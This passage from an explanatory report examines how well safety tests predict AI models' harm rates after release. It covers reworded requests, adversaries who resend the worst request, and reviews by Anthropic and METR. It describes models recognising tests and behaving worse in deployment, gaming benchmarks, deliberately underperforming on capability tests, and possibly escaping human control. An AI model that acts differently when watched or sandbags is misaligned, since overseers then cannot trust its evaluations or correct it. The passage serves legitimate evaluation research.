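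The method forecasts the level that one request in n exceeds, and the highest of n requests has a 63% chance of being above that level. A perfect forecast of the level would therefore be too low 63% of the time, rather than half the time as Jones and colleagues say. The 34% rate suggests that the line tends to overestimate, which is the better error for a decision about safety. In a separate experiment, the researchers also found a slight overestimate, which grew with the length of the forecast.

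Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would have an elicitation probability above one half. Angell and colleagues later showed that importance sampling could reduce the compute needed for such measurements.

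The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, since this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But a billion requests is a million times the size of a 1,000-request test, and nobody has checked whether the line holds that far.

### Rewordings and unseen requests

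A forecast about future requests also has to allow for the different ways people phrase the same question. Angell and colleagues took harmful requests, such as one asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and had another model reword them without trying to get around any safeguards. The estimated harm rates often changed by several orders of magnitude.

| Model | Estimated harm rate, original wording | Estimated harm rate, worst of 25 rewordings |
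|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

A test that includes only one wording of each question can therefore give a badly wrong estimate for the question in general. If users used each of the 26 wordings equally often, Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate on this question would be at least 1%, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

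Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst harm rate among unseen requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a harm rate of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new requests has a higher one is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For instance, if 1% of test requests have a harm rate above 0.1, 100 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one such request. The researchers pooled the 25 rewordings of 309 requests, estimated F from a random 30% of them, and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%.

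The random split makes this an easy test. With 25 rewordings of each request, there is only about a 4% chance that at least one of the 309 requests had no rewording in the first group. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. It doesn't show whether the method can do the same for requests on new subjects, which splitting the data by original request would test.

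Both forecasting methods assume that future requests are independent draws from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but don't study what happens when it fails. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real requests arrive.

### When the requests change

Some changes in the requests are easy to correct for. Suppose 2% of test requests are about drug doses, one in 1,000 of these draws a harmful answer, and other requests are safe. The overall harm rate is then 0.00002. If dose requests rise to 10% after release, the evaluator can multiply the same one-in-1,000 rate by the new share to get 0.0001.

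This works only for kinds of request that the test included. If a share δ of the runs after release comes from requests unlike any in the test, the overall harm rate could be as high as c + δ. A claim that harm occurs less than once in a million runs therefore requires δ to be below one in a million too, unless the evaluator knows something about how the policy handles new kinds of request. For example, after 3 million clean runs, the upper limit on the harm rate is one in a million. If one request in 1,000 is of a new kind after release, and one in 100 of those gets a harmful answer, the true rate is ten times that limit.

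An adversary can deliberately change the distribution by finding the worst request and sending it repeatedly, so the average over ordinary requests matters little to them. In the forecasting example, the worst of 100,000 requests typically has an elicitation probability of 1.7%, and an adversary who finds it and sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of success. Jones and colleagues' forecasts cover adversaries who draw requests from a fixed distribution, but not those who adjust their requests in response to the model's answers.

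An evaluator can also search for the worst request, but Jones and colleagues point out that the search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss real ones because it targets the wrong kind of attack.

### When the policy recognises the test

Even if the test requests match users' requests perfectly, a test estimate can be wrong about deployment if the policy detects tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose a policy causes harm in one in 1,000 runs that it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests and 99% of real runs correctly, its harm rate is 0.00001 in testing and 0.00099 in deployment.

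A test of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding no harm. If it finds none, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.0003, less than a third of the true rate. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the true rate. After a million test runs with ten harmful answers, the 95% interval is 0.0000048 to 0.000018, and the true rate is more than 50 times the upper end. Importance sampling has the same problem, because its weights correct for the altered model but not for how the test changes the model's behavior.

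One partial check is to look for runs in which the model mentions that it is being tested. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts without such remarks, but warned that this falls far short of ruling out subtler forms of recognition. In the example, if the model mentions the test in half of the runs where it recognises one, excluding the runs with a mention raises the measured harm rate only from 0.00001 to 0.00002.

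Training can also make test results differ from real behaviour. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game the benchmarks. Cotra adds that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to escape human control.

### What developers and reviewers conclude from tests

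Anthropic explains in its guide to safety evaluations that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. The company still uses such results to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs.

Test results are only one part of the argument about catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing harmful aims across many situations) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the models' actual training, and an assessment of their behaviour. It acknowledges limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their behaviour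 might change suddenly as they grow.

A clean assessment is more reassuring if it has high sensitivity, meaning a high probability of detecting a misaligned model. Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 10% and the assessment never flags an aligned model. A clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1% if the sensitivity is 90%, but only to about 5% if it is 50%. Sensitivity was the main point of disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the assessment.

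METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they found the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but made no redactions.

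A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whether or not it recognises a test, so an argument from limited capabilities doesn't require the test runs to represent real use. The capability tests must still be accurate, which they won't be if the model deliberately underperforms, and the argument has to be made again for each more capable model.
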